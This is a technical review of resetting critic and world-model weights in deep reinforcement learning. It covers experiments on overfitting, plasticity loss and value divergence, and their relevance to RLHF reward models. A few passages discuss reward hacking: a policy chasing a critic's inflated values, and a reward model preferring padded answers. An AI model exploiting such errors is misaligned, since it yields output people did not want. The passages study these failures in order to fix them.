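These gains depended on keeping the replay buffer, since emptying it at each reset forced DrQ to learn almost from scratch. The agents also kept collecting new experience throughout these experiments, and a better agent collects better experience. The final scores therefore reflect both the direct effect of resetting the weights and the effect of the better data that followed.

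Resetting DrQ's weights while keeping its optimiser averages worked almost as well as resetting both, and clearing only the averages changed nothing. Asadi and colleagues did see gains from clearing the averages alone, but in a different Atari agent. Returning the layers to the exact values they had at the start of training worked as well as drawing new random ones, which rules out an unlucky initial draw as the cause of the problem that resets fix. One reset gave most of the benefit in some tasks, while others needed several. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten per run.

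### How resets compare with simpler safeguards

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether other ways of preventing overfitting would also help. They added either a weight penalty or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. SAC scored 412 with the penalty and 219 with dropout, compared with 501 with no penalty, dropout or resets. DrQ also got worse with each method.

Sokar and colleagues found less of an advantage from resets. On Atari, periodic resets and weight decay performed about equally well, but both did worse than ReDo, which replaces only dormant units. On two simulated-robot tasks using SAC, ReDo was the only one of the three methods that didn't lower performance. Their agents and reset settings differed from Nikishin's, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit of resets depends on the set-up.

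In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) tested resets with and without data augmentation in DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ. Resets consistently produced large improvements without augmentation, but helped slightly or hurt performance when it was used. Augmentation alone beat resets alone. Zaidi and colleagues found similar results in image classifiers, where resets added nothing once other safeguards were in place. However, the original DrQ, which also used augmentation, gained 193 points from resets, so augmentation doesn't always make resets redundant.

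### Critics that collapse or diverge

In two cases, Nikishin and colleagues looked closely at what had gone wrong in the critic. Both involve the way these critics learn. After an action $a$ in situation $s$, the critic adjusts its prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The critic's own prediction is part of its target, so an error can sustain itself.

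In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds. Some DrQ runs never learned to do this. Their critics had collapsed, settling on useless predictions. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, for example, almost every target is also zero, so the predictions look correct. About 2% of the agent's attempts in the buffer had reached the goal, but the critic had failed to learn from them. With resets, DrQ learned a near-optimal policy.

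The opposite failure occurred in a task where a two-legged robot has to stand up. The critic's predictions grew far too large, and hundreds of thousands of further steps did not correct them. Recovery is slow because the critic's target is computed from its own predictions. Suppose the true value is 100, the reward at each step is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the critic predicts 10,000 everywhere, its target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}901$, so a full round of learning removes only 1% of the error. A fresh critic starts with predictions near zero, so its error is never more than about 100. On the robot task, DrQ scored close to zero without resets and near the maximum with them.

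The critic's diverging predictions are the closest these experiments come to reward hacking, because the actor trains to choose whatever the critic rates highly. DrQ already used a second critic, a common protection against overestimation, but it wasn't enough. The buffer still held the correct rewards, so the reset critic could learn from them. In RLHF, a PPO critic that trains on the rewards collected in a batch doesn't use its own predictions as targets, so errors of this kind are less likely to sustain themselves.

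### Agents designed around resets

If resets make a high replay ratio safe, developers can plan for one from the start. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) built versions of SAC and SPR that make about ten times as many updates as usual. They argue that every update uses up some of a network's ability to learn, so agents with higher replay ratios need resets more often. Their version of SAC makes 32 updates per step and resets every weight, according to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), which uses it as a baseline. The implementation in the reinforcement-learning library nnabla-rl resets the networks and optimisers every 2.56 million updates by default, which is every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step.

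SR-SPR, a version of SPR, resets the later layers completely but moves the early, image-processing layers only 20% of the way towards random values, a form of shrink-and-perturb. This allowed up to 16 updates per step without a loss of performance.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) developed SR-SPR into BBF, an agent with a much larger 15-layer network. BBF makes eight updates per step and resets every 40,000 updates, about 20 times in a run. The larger network did better with stronger resets, so they moved its early layers 50% of the way towards random values. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) reports an interquartile mean of 1.045 for BBF on Atari 100k, which puts it slightly above the human tester after the same two hours of play.

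Resets explain only part of BBF's performance. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed its components one at a time, performance fell clearly without resets, but it also fell without weight decay or any of several other components. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks resets third among BBF's ingredients, behind the larger network and the higher replay ratio. SR-SPR also used resets, but its performance still collapsed when the researchers simply enlarged its network.

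The advantage may also fade with more data. Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR and SR-SPR for a million steps instead of 100,000, with two updates per step and resets continuing throughout. SR-SPR's early lead over SPR disappeared by the end. Nikishin's team had found that resets still helped SPR with twice the usual data, but this run used ten times the usual amount.

### Is it the critic or the actor?

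Nikishin and colleagues reset DrQ's actor, critic and target critic (a copy of the critic whose predictions are used in the critic's training targets) separately. Resetting the critic had the largest effect in most tasks, but resetting all three together was the most reliable. They suspect that the critic mattered more because DrQ's encoder, the part that processes images, learns only from the critic's errors.

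Ma and colleagues used a method called plasticity injection to test the actor and critic separately. It freezes a trained network and adds a new one alongside it that can learn freely. The predictions don't change at first, so the agent regains the ability to learn without losing what it knows. The researchers trained DrQ-v2 to make a two-legged robot run, without data augmentation for the first million steps. They then turned augmentation on and applied the injection to either the actor or the critic. Injecting the critic improved performance significantly, which suggests that the critic was the bottleneck. In runs that had used augmentation from the start, injecting either network made no difference.

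Another experiment replaced the encoder with a frozen network pretrained on a large set of photographs. Augmentation still made a big difference, so the problem was not in the encoder. An RLHF critic is also built on a pretrained network, and this result suggests that good pretrained features alone don't prevent problems in the layers that turn them into predictions.

Yang, Schukat and colleagues (2025) found no such difference in a more recent comparison, *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*. They trained agents on sequences of 50 related tasks. In the navigation sequences, the goal or the obstacles moved between tasks, and in the robot sequences, the required running speed changed. The agents used TD3, another method with an actor and a critic, and stored successful action sequences to guide them in new tasks. The table gives average returns, where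 higher is better.

| Tasks | Actor reset | Critic reset | Both reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, goal moves | −21.32 | −19.98 | −6.74 |
| Navigation, obstacles move | −7.81 | −7.76 | −7.72 |
| Navigation, both move | −3.42 | −3.46 | −3.25 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 71.16 | 69.24 | 93.85 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 77.15 | 76.47 | 80.25 |
| Half Cheetah (two-legged robot) | −26.14 | −28.66 | −3.58 |

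Resetting both the actor and the critic always scored highest, sometimes by a lot, while resetting only the critic did about as well as resetting only the actor. The experiment had no version without resets, so it can't show whether any of them helped. Much of the performance also came from the stored action sequences. On Hopper, an agent that learned nothing and only replayed the best stored sequence scored 67.48, almost as much as the agent with only its critic reset.

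This is still the closest of these experiments to replacing the reward model in RLHF. When the required speed changes, so does the reward, and a critic trained on the old task still predicts returns under the old reward. If the results carry over, resetting only the critic when the reward model is replaced would capture just part of the benefit, because the policy is also adapted to the old reward.

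### Resetting a learned world model

In simulated control, the best parallel to a reward model is a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to an action. The agent trains largely on these predictions instead of real experience, so errors in them can mislead it.

In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) first tried the usual remedy of resetting the agent. They tested it on the Hopper robot with MBPO, which trains a SAC agent mostly on simulated experience. At 32 updates per step, resets greatly improved ordinary SAC but made MBPO worse. The agent inside MBPO didn't seem to be overfitting, since its performance kept improving up to 40 updates per step. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the world model produces so much varied, slightly noisy data that the agent has little chance to memorise it.

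The world model did overfit, because it trains on the much smaller supply of real experience. Updating it five or ten times as often as usual lowered MBPO's performance considerably on Hopper. As in the earlier buffer experiment, the data wasn't the cause. When a new run started with experience collected by one of these poorly performing agents, the new world model had smaller errors and the new agent learned much faster.

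So they reset the world model but not the agent. MBPO's world model is an ensemble of seven networks, and they replaced the last two hidden layers of each one every 20,000 steps. In DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, they reset only the part that predicts the next state, moving its weights 80% of the way towards random values every 200,000 steps. Both agents kept their real experience and continued to collect more. Each cell gives the score without resets, then with them.

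| World-model updates | DreamerV2, 20 tasks | MBPO, Hopper | MBPO, Walker2d | MBPO, Humanoid | MBPO, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 687 → 633 | 3,455 → 3,588 | 3,812 → 3,612 | 4,012 → 3,123 | 10,893 → 10,024 |
| 2 × default | not reported | 3,345 → 3,643 | 4,133 → 3,910 | 4,452 → 3,904 | 11,093 → 10,937 |
| 5 × default | 617 → 700 | 2,374 → 3,781 | 3,997 → 4,128 | 3,546 → 4,321 | 11,783 → 11,393 |
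| 10 × default | 534 → 673 | 2,631 → 3,123 | 2,398 → 3,266 | 3,135 → 4,104 | 11,847 → 11,748 |

With MBPO, resets helped on every task except HalfCheetah at five and ten times the default update rate for the world model, but mostly did harm at the default rate. The gains shrink further when each method uses its best setting. The best score is then slightly higher without resets on Walker2d, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and clearly higher with them only on Hopper. Resets therefore mostly made up for losses that developers could have avoided by updating the world model less often. With SAC, by contrast, resets raised the best achievable score.

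Qiao and colleagues also measured whether resets made the world model more accurate. Late in training, MBPO's world model fitted the agent's own experience better with resets than without. It was also more accurate on experience from a separate, near-optimal SAC agent that had trained for a million steps. This is especially relevant to reward models, which need the same kind of accuracy once the policy has improved. However, the agents with resets performed better and so collected better data, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

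Resets of the world model worked best when they replaced the last two layers. Replacing the first two layers, or two at random, sometimes did harm. Resetting all seven networks in the ensemble worked better than resetting only some of them. Resets tended to help less with larger ensembles, though not consistently.

The parallel with reward models is limited in an important way, because the resets didn't touch the separate component that DreamerV2 uses to predict rewards. They changed only the agent's predictions of how the world would behave.

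### What carries over to RLHF

Like the networks in these experiments, a critic during PPO keeps training as its data grows, and so does a reward model that developers update with each new batch of labels. Developers could easily copy the buffer experiment by training a fresh reward model on all the labels collected so far, then testing it and the current one on comparisons that neither has seen. If the fresh model is clearly better, the current one has failed to learn all it could from its data. A reset would help little if the two do equally well.

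Unlike a reward model's score, a game's score is correct by definition, and the replay buffer records it for every action the agent has tried. If the critic overrates an action, the agent tries it, gets a low score and adds that correction to its data. In RLHF, a reset critic would relearn the reward model's inflated scores, and the reward model gets no correction until someone labels the overrated answer or one like it.

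The networks also differ from reward models. Most were small, and none of those that were reset had been pretrained. The SPR resets are the closest to giving a reward model a new head, because they replaced only the last layer. Resetting SPR's whole network noticeably lowered its score because the earlier layers held useful knowledge about the games, and a language model's backbone holds far more knowledge than those layers did.

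Data reuse is probably the most important difference between these settings and RLHF. The large gains came from agents that trained repeatedly on the same experience, while resets cut SAC's score by about a fifth at one update per environment step. Even that setting reuses data heavily, because each update draws a whole batch from the buffer. RLHF usually reuses its labels and answers far less. On this evidence, resets are more likely to hurt performance than improve it in a standard RLHF run, unless developers train the reward model or critic for many passes over the same data.

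## Why do critic resets help when they do?

Nikishin and colleagues attributed the failures that resets repair to primacy bias, in which a critic overfits its early data. Later researchers proposed two other causes: the critic may lose plasticity, or its value estimates may diverge. An improvement after a reset doesn't show which explanation is right, because resetting the weights removes memorised data, unresponsive units and inflated predictions together. However, the explanations predict different symptoms in a failing critic before the reset.

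| Explanation | Predictions on training data | Predictions on new data from the same policy | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to early data | Accurate | Poor | Error on new data stays high |
| Lost plasticity | Poor on recent data | Poor | Slower improvement than in a fresh network |
| Diverging values | Far too high | Far too high | Values keep growing, or take very long to come down |

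The cause matters for RLHF because each of these faults needs particular conditions, and PPO doesn't always supply them.

### How researchers measure the faults

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, measured overestimation as the critic's prediction minus the reward that the policy went on to collect, averaged over five attempts. For overfitting they used a ratio:

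$$o = \frac{\text{average error on held-out experience}}{\text{average error on training experience}},$$

where the error is the squared gap between a prediction and its training target. A critic that has memorised its data has a small denominator and a large ratio.

Plasticity is harder to measure. *AltNet* (2025) says a network has lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised copy. Most researchers rely on indirect signs, such as the share of dormant units, the size of the weights, or the effective rank, which roughly counts how many independent features a layer computes.

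Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use a direct test. They take the critic's current predictions, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each, and train the network for a fixed number of steps to fit the results. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial loss that this training removes:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

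If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The targets always lie close to the current predictions, so the test starts out equally hard for every network, and scores from different stages of training can be compared.

### How values explode

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated Nikishin's heavy-priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. A SAC agent was trained on 1,000 random data points for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training resumed. More priming delayed learning but didn't always prevent it.

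During priming, the critic's predictions started at sensible values and then grew enormously, even for the actions in its own training data. A critic that had merely overfitted would have predicted those values correctly. Hussing and colleagues propose that the growth happens in a loop:

1. The current actor chooses the next action in the critic's target. With so little data, that action is often one the agent has never tried, so no recorded reward corrects the critic's prediction for it.
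2. The actor moves towards untried actions that the critic overvalues.
3. The inflated prediction enters the target for the recorded action, and the critic raises its prediction there too.
4. Adam's running averages amplify the resulting large gradients and push the values up further.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers added a penalty that kept the actor close to recorded actions during priming. The values still grew, but diverged much less. In the second, they replaced Adam with simpler optimisers. Divergence almost disappeared with gradient descent plus ordinary momentum, and got worse with RMSProp, which keeps only Adam's scaling by past squared gradients. That scaling therefore seems to contribute more to the divergence than ordinary momentum does. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it depended on the network's activation function. With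 the more common ReLU units, plain gradient descent made the actor diverge instead. Dropping Adam also isn't a practical fix, because critics can learn far too slowly without it.

Priming is an artificial worst case, but values also diverged in ordinary training at high replay ratios. Hussing and colleagues trained five SAC agents to make a humanoid robot run, with 32 updates per step. The agents' values diverged at different times, some of them well into training, and the critics' training losses became very large. Neither overfitting nor primacy bias explains these runs well, because overfitting should make the training loss small and primacy bias should cause harm early.

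### A one-line alternative to resets

If the fault is divergence, developers can try to prevent it. Hussing and colleagues changed one line of the critic's code so that the features going into its head always have length one:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert}.$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $w$ holds the head's weights. A prediction can never be larger than the length of $w$. If a bad update doubled every feature for an untried action, an ordinary critic's prediction would double, but the normalised critic's wouldn't change. The normalised critic's predictions can grow past the old limit only if $w$ gets longer, and $w$ is also used in the predictions for actions with recorded rewards.

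With this change, the agent began learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates, and its value estimates settled at about the right scale. Weight decay, dropout and SAC's usual safeguard, taking the lower of two critics' predictions, had all failed to stop the divergence.

The researchers then compared normalisation against resets on 15 control tasks. Each reset replaced every weight in the actor and critic but kept the replay buffer, and the agent continued to collect experience. Normalised SAC with no resets and 8 updates per step matched ordinary SAC with resets and 32 updates per step, on both the mean and the interquartile mean. It needed a quarter of the updates and didn't have to relearn anything after a reset.

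So a reset can repair a fault that a small design change would have prevented. Prevention also avoids the harm done between resets, when a diverging critic trains the actor to pursue imaginary rewards and the actor collects its data accordingly. Benchmark scores don't show this harm directly. On tasks with a simulated dog, which are unusually hard, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalised agent performed very well with one update per step. Hussing and colleagues conclude that resets work only if the policy can earn some reward before its weights are wiped, because otherwise the buffer holds nothing useful to relearn from.

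### What resets still add

Resets still helped the normalised agent. It did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting only its actor recovered a meaningful part of that drop. Resetting both the actor and the critic gave the best mean and interquartile mean of any version. Part of the original benefit of resets therefore came from resetting the actor.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a case where critic resets helped even though the critic had not diverged. As a deliberate stress test, they trained SAC with very wide critics and no normalisation, and stopped any run in which the critic's loss or values exploded. On the HalfCheetah robot at 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but its values stayed in the hundreds and the agent kept improving. With periodic critic resets,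 the agent improved further and finished ahead in all six paired runs.

Dormant units didn't predict divergence, though. On two other robots, Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged while others with identical settings didn't. Ranking runs by their dormant units at step 15,000 placed a run that later diverged above one that didn't only 38% of the time on Walker2d and 37% on Ant, when guessing would give 50%. Ranking them by how fast the critic's values had grown was right 78% and 98% of the time. The number of dormant units is therefore the wrong signal for deciding when to reset a critic to prevent divergence. In the same study, adding layer normalisation to the critic reduced the number of diverging Walker2d runs from 17 of 32 to none, but it also lowered the typical score.

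### Resets against other regularisers

Nauman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They sorted nine methods into three groups and built 64 SAC designs, one for each combination of at most one method per group. They tested these on 14 walking and object-handling tasks, at 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten runs for each.

| Group | Methods | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Methods against overestimation | Lower of two critics; two ways of adjusting the critic's pessimism during training | Often harmful alongside methods from the other groups |
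| General network regularisers | Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay | Layer normalisation essential on dog tasks but poor on object handling, where spectral normalisation did better |
| Methods against plasticity loss | Full resets, a different activation function, an optimiser that seeks flat minima | Resets clearly the best of the three |

At 16 updates per step, full resets were the most reliable single method across both sets of tasks, a better result than the priming experiments alone would lead one to expect. Resets combined with layer normalisation also did exceptionally well on the movement tasks. Weight decay did little by itself but helped considerably when combined with resets.

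Resets are meant to restore a network's plasticity, but they also reduced the critic's overestimation of values. They did so more effectively than methods designed for that purpose, as did layer and spectral normalisation. Researchers who see a benefit from resets therefore can't conclude that the network had lost plasticity, since the benefit may have come from reduced overestimation.

No single measurement explained performance in every setting. Overestimation had the strongest link with poor scores in most settings, but on the dog tasks the size of the critic's gradients predicted scores better. On the other movement tasks, dormant units were also associated with low scores. That association is compatible with Bu and colleagues' findings, because a critic with many dormant units can learn poorly without its values exploding.

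### When the critic's problem comes from elsewhere

A critic can also show the usual symptoms and gain little from a reset. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actor in SAC to as little as 1% of its normal number of weights and left the critics at full size. Scores fell, the critics overfitted more, and more of their units went dormant. Resetting the critics' output layers every 50,000 steps did little for performance. In DrQ, resetting all the critics' layers after the image encoder did not notably help either.

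The small actors did badly because of the data they collected. A full-sized actor also did badly when trained on a small actor's experience, and in SAC, the smallest actor usually improved when trained on a full-sized actor's experience. The small actors explored too little, and SAC's critics made this worse by undervaluing actions, because SAC uses the lower of two predictions. Using the average or the higher one often raised scores substantially. A reset critic learns the same low values because the replay buffer and the rule for computing targets stay the same.

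Undervaluation may also explain why resets sometimes help. On a task where a one-legged robot hops, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets beat their normalised agent. They suspected that each reset briefly interrupts the pessimism of the paired critics. When they replaced the normalised agent's paired critics with a single critic, it beat the version with resets, but using a single critic worked in only a few environments.

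### When plasticity falls

Bordne and Biedenkapp used their test to see when agents lose plasticity. They trained SAC on three robot tasks and added random errors to either the robot's sensor readings or its movements. For some agents, they reset the actor, critics and optimiser averages every 200,000 steps, so the results don't isolate the effect of resetting the critics. They ran each condition five times.

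On the two harder tasks, with heavy sensor noise, plasticity fell mostly at the start of training. It fell again after each reset, but by less each time, and with resets alone the later drops became negligible. This pattern somewhat supports the original idea that early training is especially harmful. A network that restarts with a large, varied buffer seems to lose less plasticity than one that starts with almost no data. The pattern also suggests resetting often at first and less often later, though Bordne and Biedenkapp didn't test such a schedule.

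Adding layer normalisation to resets helped when noise affected movements, but resets alone did better at all three levels of sensor noise. With both methods, some plasticity still disappeared after every reset. Nauman and colleagues had found that the same combination performed very well on movement tasks without noise, so developers can't assume that two helpful methods will work better together.

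The worst failures again involved diverging values. On one of the hard tasks, ordinary SAC's values exploded under heavy sensor noise and training never recovered. Lost plasticity and overfitting on their own tended to cause gradual declines. On the easiest task, noise made the critics more plastic, and agents with more plastic critics scored slightly worse. High plasticity is therefore not enough to make a critic good, and a reset that restores it may not improve the policy.

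### Why new data can have little effect

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, offer a theoretical reason why a trained critic might respond weakly to new experience. Suppose the replay buffer gains one episode at a time. After episode $k$, its contents are a mixture of old and new:

$$\mu_k = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mu_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\,d_k,$$

where $\mu_{k-1}$ is the earlier data and $d_k$ is the latest episode. If the critic has already fitted the earlier data as well as it can, that data's gradient is zero. When the targets don't change, the only gradient left comes from the new episode, and its weight is $1/k$. The tenth episode supplies a tenth of the training signal it would supply alone, and the thousandth supplies a thousandth. Very small gradients can leave training stuck on plateaus.

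The theory's second mechanism involves the starting weights. If they are random, a very wide network can almost certainly adjust its predictions for different inputs independently, but weights left over from earlier training carry no such guarantee. Fresh or partly fresh weights address this problem but don't change how much of the buffer is new. A reset critic has large gradients again, but most of them come from old data.

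Wu and colleagues therefore change the sampling so that each data point's chance of selection falls linearly with its age until it reaches a minimum. On a humanoid running task, this raised scores by 17% to 30% at one, two and five updates per step, with the largest gain at five. Favouring old data did worse than sampling evenly. The best result came from combining the new sampling with shrink-and-perturb, which fits the claim that the two methods address different problems. The derivation is idealised, since real critics never fit their data perfectly and their targets keep changing.

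New labels are also only part of the data when developers retrain a reward model on all the labels collected so far. If batches are equal in size, the tenth makes up 10% of the data, and a reset doesn't increase that share. In contrast, all the data in a PPO critic's current batch is new.

### What happens when training discards old data

All the agents above learn from a replay buffer, which a reset network can use to recover. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains only on experience from the current policy. It therefore has less chance to overfit early data, but it has no buffer to retrain a reset network on.

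*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that plasticity loss still occurs in on-policy training. The study trained PPO agents for ten rounds on a maze game and on CoinRun, a platform game, using a set of 100 levels in each round. Between rounds, the researchers either shuffled the image's pixels, replaced the levels with new ones, or added new levels to the old. In the maze game, when the pixels or levels changed, agents that kept their weights got worse over the rounds relative to agents whose weights were all reset. When levels accumulated, agents that kept their weights benefited somewhat from earlier training but did worse than reset agents on levels they had never seen. The new levels came from the same generator as the old, so even a mild change in data was enough to cause plasticity loss.

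The choice of remedy mattered a great deal:

| Method | Result with PPO in the maze game |
|---|---|
| Resetting the final layers of the policy and critic | Failed under all three changes |
| Plasticity injection | Worse than doing nothing under all three changes |
| ReDo (resetting dormant units) | Some benefit, but worse than doing nothing when levels accumulated |
| Layer normalisation | Fixed performance on training levels, but not reliably on new ones |
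| Layer normalisation with soft shrink-and-perturb, or with a pull towards the initial weights | Best overall |

Soft shrink-and-perturb shrinks the weights and adds noise after every training step, in much smaller amounts than the usual version. Results on CoinRun were similar, and on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, both soft shrink-and-perturb and the pull towards initial weights raised the score. The failure of final-layer resets matters because they helped SPR on Atari and are the easiest resets to apply to a language model. In PPO, small continuous corrections to the whole network worked better than occasional large corrections to part of it.

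Large corrections can also destabilise PPO. McCutcheon and colleagues trained a four-legged robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. None of the 15 runs with their gradual unit resets had a collapse, defined as a large, lasting drop in reward. Collapses did occur with ReDo and other methods that replace whole units, and with no resets. When only larger drops counted as collapses, ReDo had none either, though some methods never scored high enough to fall that far.

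In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) question whether the network's weights are the real problem in this kind of task. A PPO policy for a robot usually outputs an average movement and adds random variation with a standard deviation $\sigma$, which tends to shrink during training. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the policy's gradients then grow at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature of its loss in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. At those rates, halving $\sigma$ would double the gradients and quadruple the curvature, making a previously safe learning rate too large.

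They tested this on a similar robot with changing friction, using 100 runs. They first recorded how $\sigma$ changed in PPO with a penalty on large weights, which doesn't collapse. They then made ordinary PPO, without the penalty, follow the same values of $\sigma$, and it performed just as well. When they removed the random variation from the final policies to compare them fairly, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than either of these. Dohare and colleagues had ranked continual backpropagation above the weight penalty, but they had compared the policies with the random variation left in.

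In another test, Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of a trained robot arm and reset only $\sigma$ to its starting value. The arm adapted within 100 training rounds, much faster than without the reset. They did not reset the critic, so what looks like a loss of plasticity in PPO can come from a policy that has stopped exploring.

Language models choose from a list of tokens and have no $\sigma$. The nearest equivalent is entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Grieco and colleagues leave entropy's role in other methods to future work. Juliani and Ash's agents also chose from a short list of actions. Their entropy had no detectable relation to how well they kept learning on the training levels ($R^2 = 0.005$) and only a weak one to performance on new levels. The $\sigma$ explanation may therefore not extend to RLHF.

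### How much of this applies to RLHF

Divergence has the strongest evidence of the three causes, but PPO on a language model lacks most of the conditions that cause it. The critic doesn't have to score tokens the policy never chose, and it learns mainly from collected rewards, although common versions of PPO mix in some of the critic's own predictions. Language models also usually have a normalisation layer just before the head, which resembles the one-line change that made most resets unnecessary for SAC. Unlike that change, these layers often include learned scaling factors that can let features grow again.

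Overfitting to early data is also less likely, because PPO reuses each batch so little. Lost plasticity is the most plausible reason to reset an RLHF critic, since Juliani and Ash found it in PPO. But their agents trained until they had largely stopped improving, then switched to new data, and repeated this ten times. A single RLHF run with a fixed reward model and a steady mix of prompts changes much less abruptly. Their setup is closer to a long project in which developers keep the same critic but repeatedly replace the reward model or the prompts. Even there, the on-policy results favour gently and continuously pulling the weights towards their starting values over resetting the head.

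The evidence from games and simulated control therefore gives little support for routine critic resets in RLHF, but better support for checking the critic first. Developers can compare its predictions with the rewards it has just trained on, then with rewards for new answers from the same policy. If the predictions are far too high even on the training batch, developers should look for divergence and fix its source. If the critic fits the batch but not the new answers, it has overfitted, and fewer passes over each batch may be enough. A reset is worth trying when the critic fits even its training batch poorly and a fresh copy trained on the same answers soon does better.

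## Which reward-model errors can a reset remove?

A reset removes a reward model's error only if training from the new weights on the saved comparisons produces a model without that error. In one simple case, training produces the same model whatever the starting weights, so the reset changes nothing.

### A training problem with one solution

Suppose developers freeze the backbone and train only a linear head. The backbone turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. For labelled pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. With an L2 penalty, which charges for large weights, training minimises

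$$L(w) = \sum_i c_i \log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot d_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ holds the head's weights, $c_i$ is how much pair $i$ counts and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss written in another form. The curvature of the whole loss is

$$\nabla^2 L(w) = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma(w\cdot d_i)\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)\big)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

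The loss on the labelled pairs has no negative curvature in any direction, and the penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so the total loss has exactly one minimum. A reset changes where training starts but doesn't change the loss. If training runs to convergence, the old head and a fresh one therefore finish with the same weights.

This head is a logistic regression on feature differences. In Ash and Adams's experiments, logistic regression was the only kind of model that warm starts barely harmed. They note that its loss is convex (bowl-shaped), unlike the losses of the deep networks that warm starts did harm.

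The argument fails without the penalty. Suppose the winner always beats the loser by equal amounts on two features. Without a penalty, every update changes both weights equally. A head that starts with its second weight 0.5 above its first keeps that gap however long it trains, because the labels don't affect it. Resetting both weights to zero would remove the gap, while a random reset would replace it with a different one. With the penalty, the gap shrinks to zero without a reset. The penalty also has to pull towards a fixed point such as zero. If it pulls towards last round's weights, the loss depends on the old head, and that head's errors can affect the final weights.

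### An example with quality and length

Take a reward model with just two features, quality and length. In every old pair, the winner was one unit better and one unit longer than the loser, so $d = (1,1)$. The old pairs together have a total weight of one, and $\lambda$ is 0.12. At the lowest point of the bowl, the push from the labels on each weight equals the pull of the penalty:

$$\sigma\big(-(w_1+w_2)\big) = 0.12\,w_1 = 0.12\,w_2.$$

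The solution is $w \approx (1,1)$, since $\sigma(-2)$ is 0.119. The labellers may have cared only about quality, but we can't tell that from the pairs, and the penalty gives both features equal weight.

Now the policy writes a padded answer that is half a unit worse and two units longer than a concise one. The padded answer leads by $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$ points, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would choose it with probability 0.82. If developers reset the head and retrain it on the same pairs, its weights return to $(1,1)$ and the probability to 0.82. Halving both weights instead cuts the lead to 0.75 points and the probability to 0.68. The ranking is still wrong, and further training on the old pairs brings back the full error.

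One corrective label has a much larger effect. A labeller compares the two answers and picks the concise one, which adds a pair with $d = (0.5,-2)$. If this label counts as much as the old data, the minimum of the loss moves to about $(2.0,-0.5)$. The padded answer now scores two points below the concise one, and its probability falls to about 0.12. Training reaches this head whether it starts from the old weights or from fresh ones.

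The correction's weight matters more than the starting point. If the old data consists of 100 pairs and the correction has the same weight as one of them, the probability falls only from 0.82 to 0.78. To bring it below one half, corrections need about a tenth of the old pairs' total weight. Qiao and colleagues describe resetting a world model as a way to give current data more influence. A reset has no such effect on a linear head trained to convergence, so developers would have to collect more corrections or give the existing ones more weight.

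### When the starting weights do matter

Real training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The table shows the result after five steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, when the old data and the corrective label are weighted equally. The rows differ only in the starting head.

| Starting head | Padded answer preferred, at the start | Padded answer preferred, after five steps | Old winner preferred, after five steps |
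|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, $(1,1)$ | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Halved, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Zero, $(0,0)$ | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

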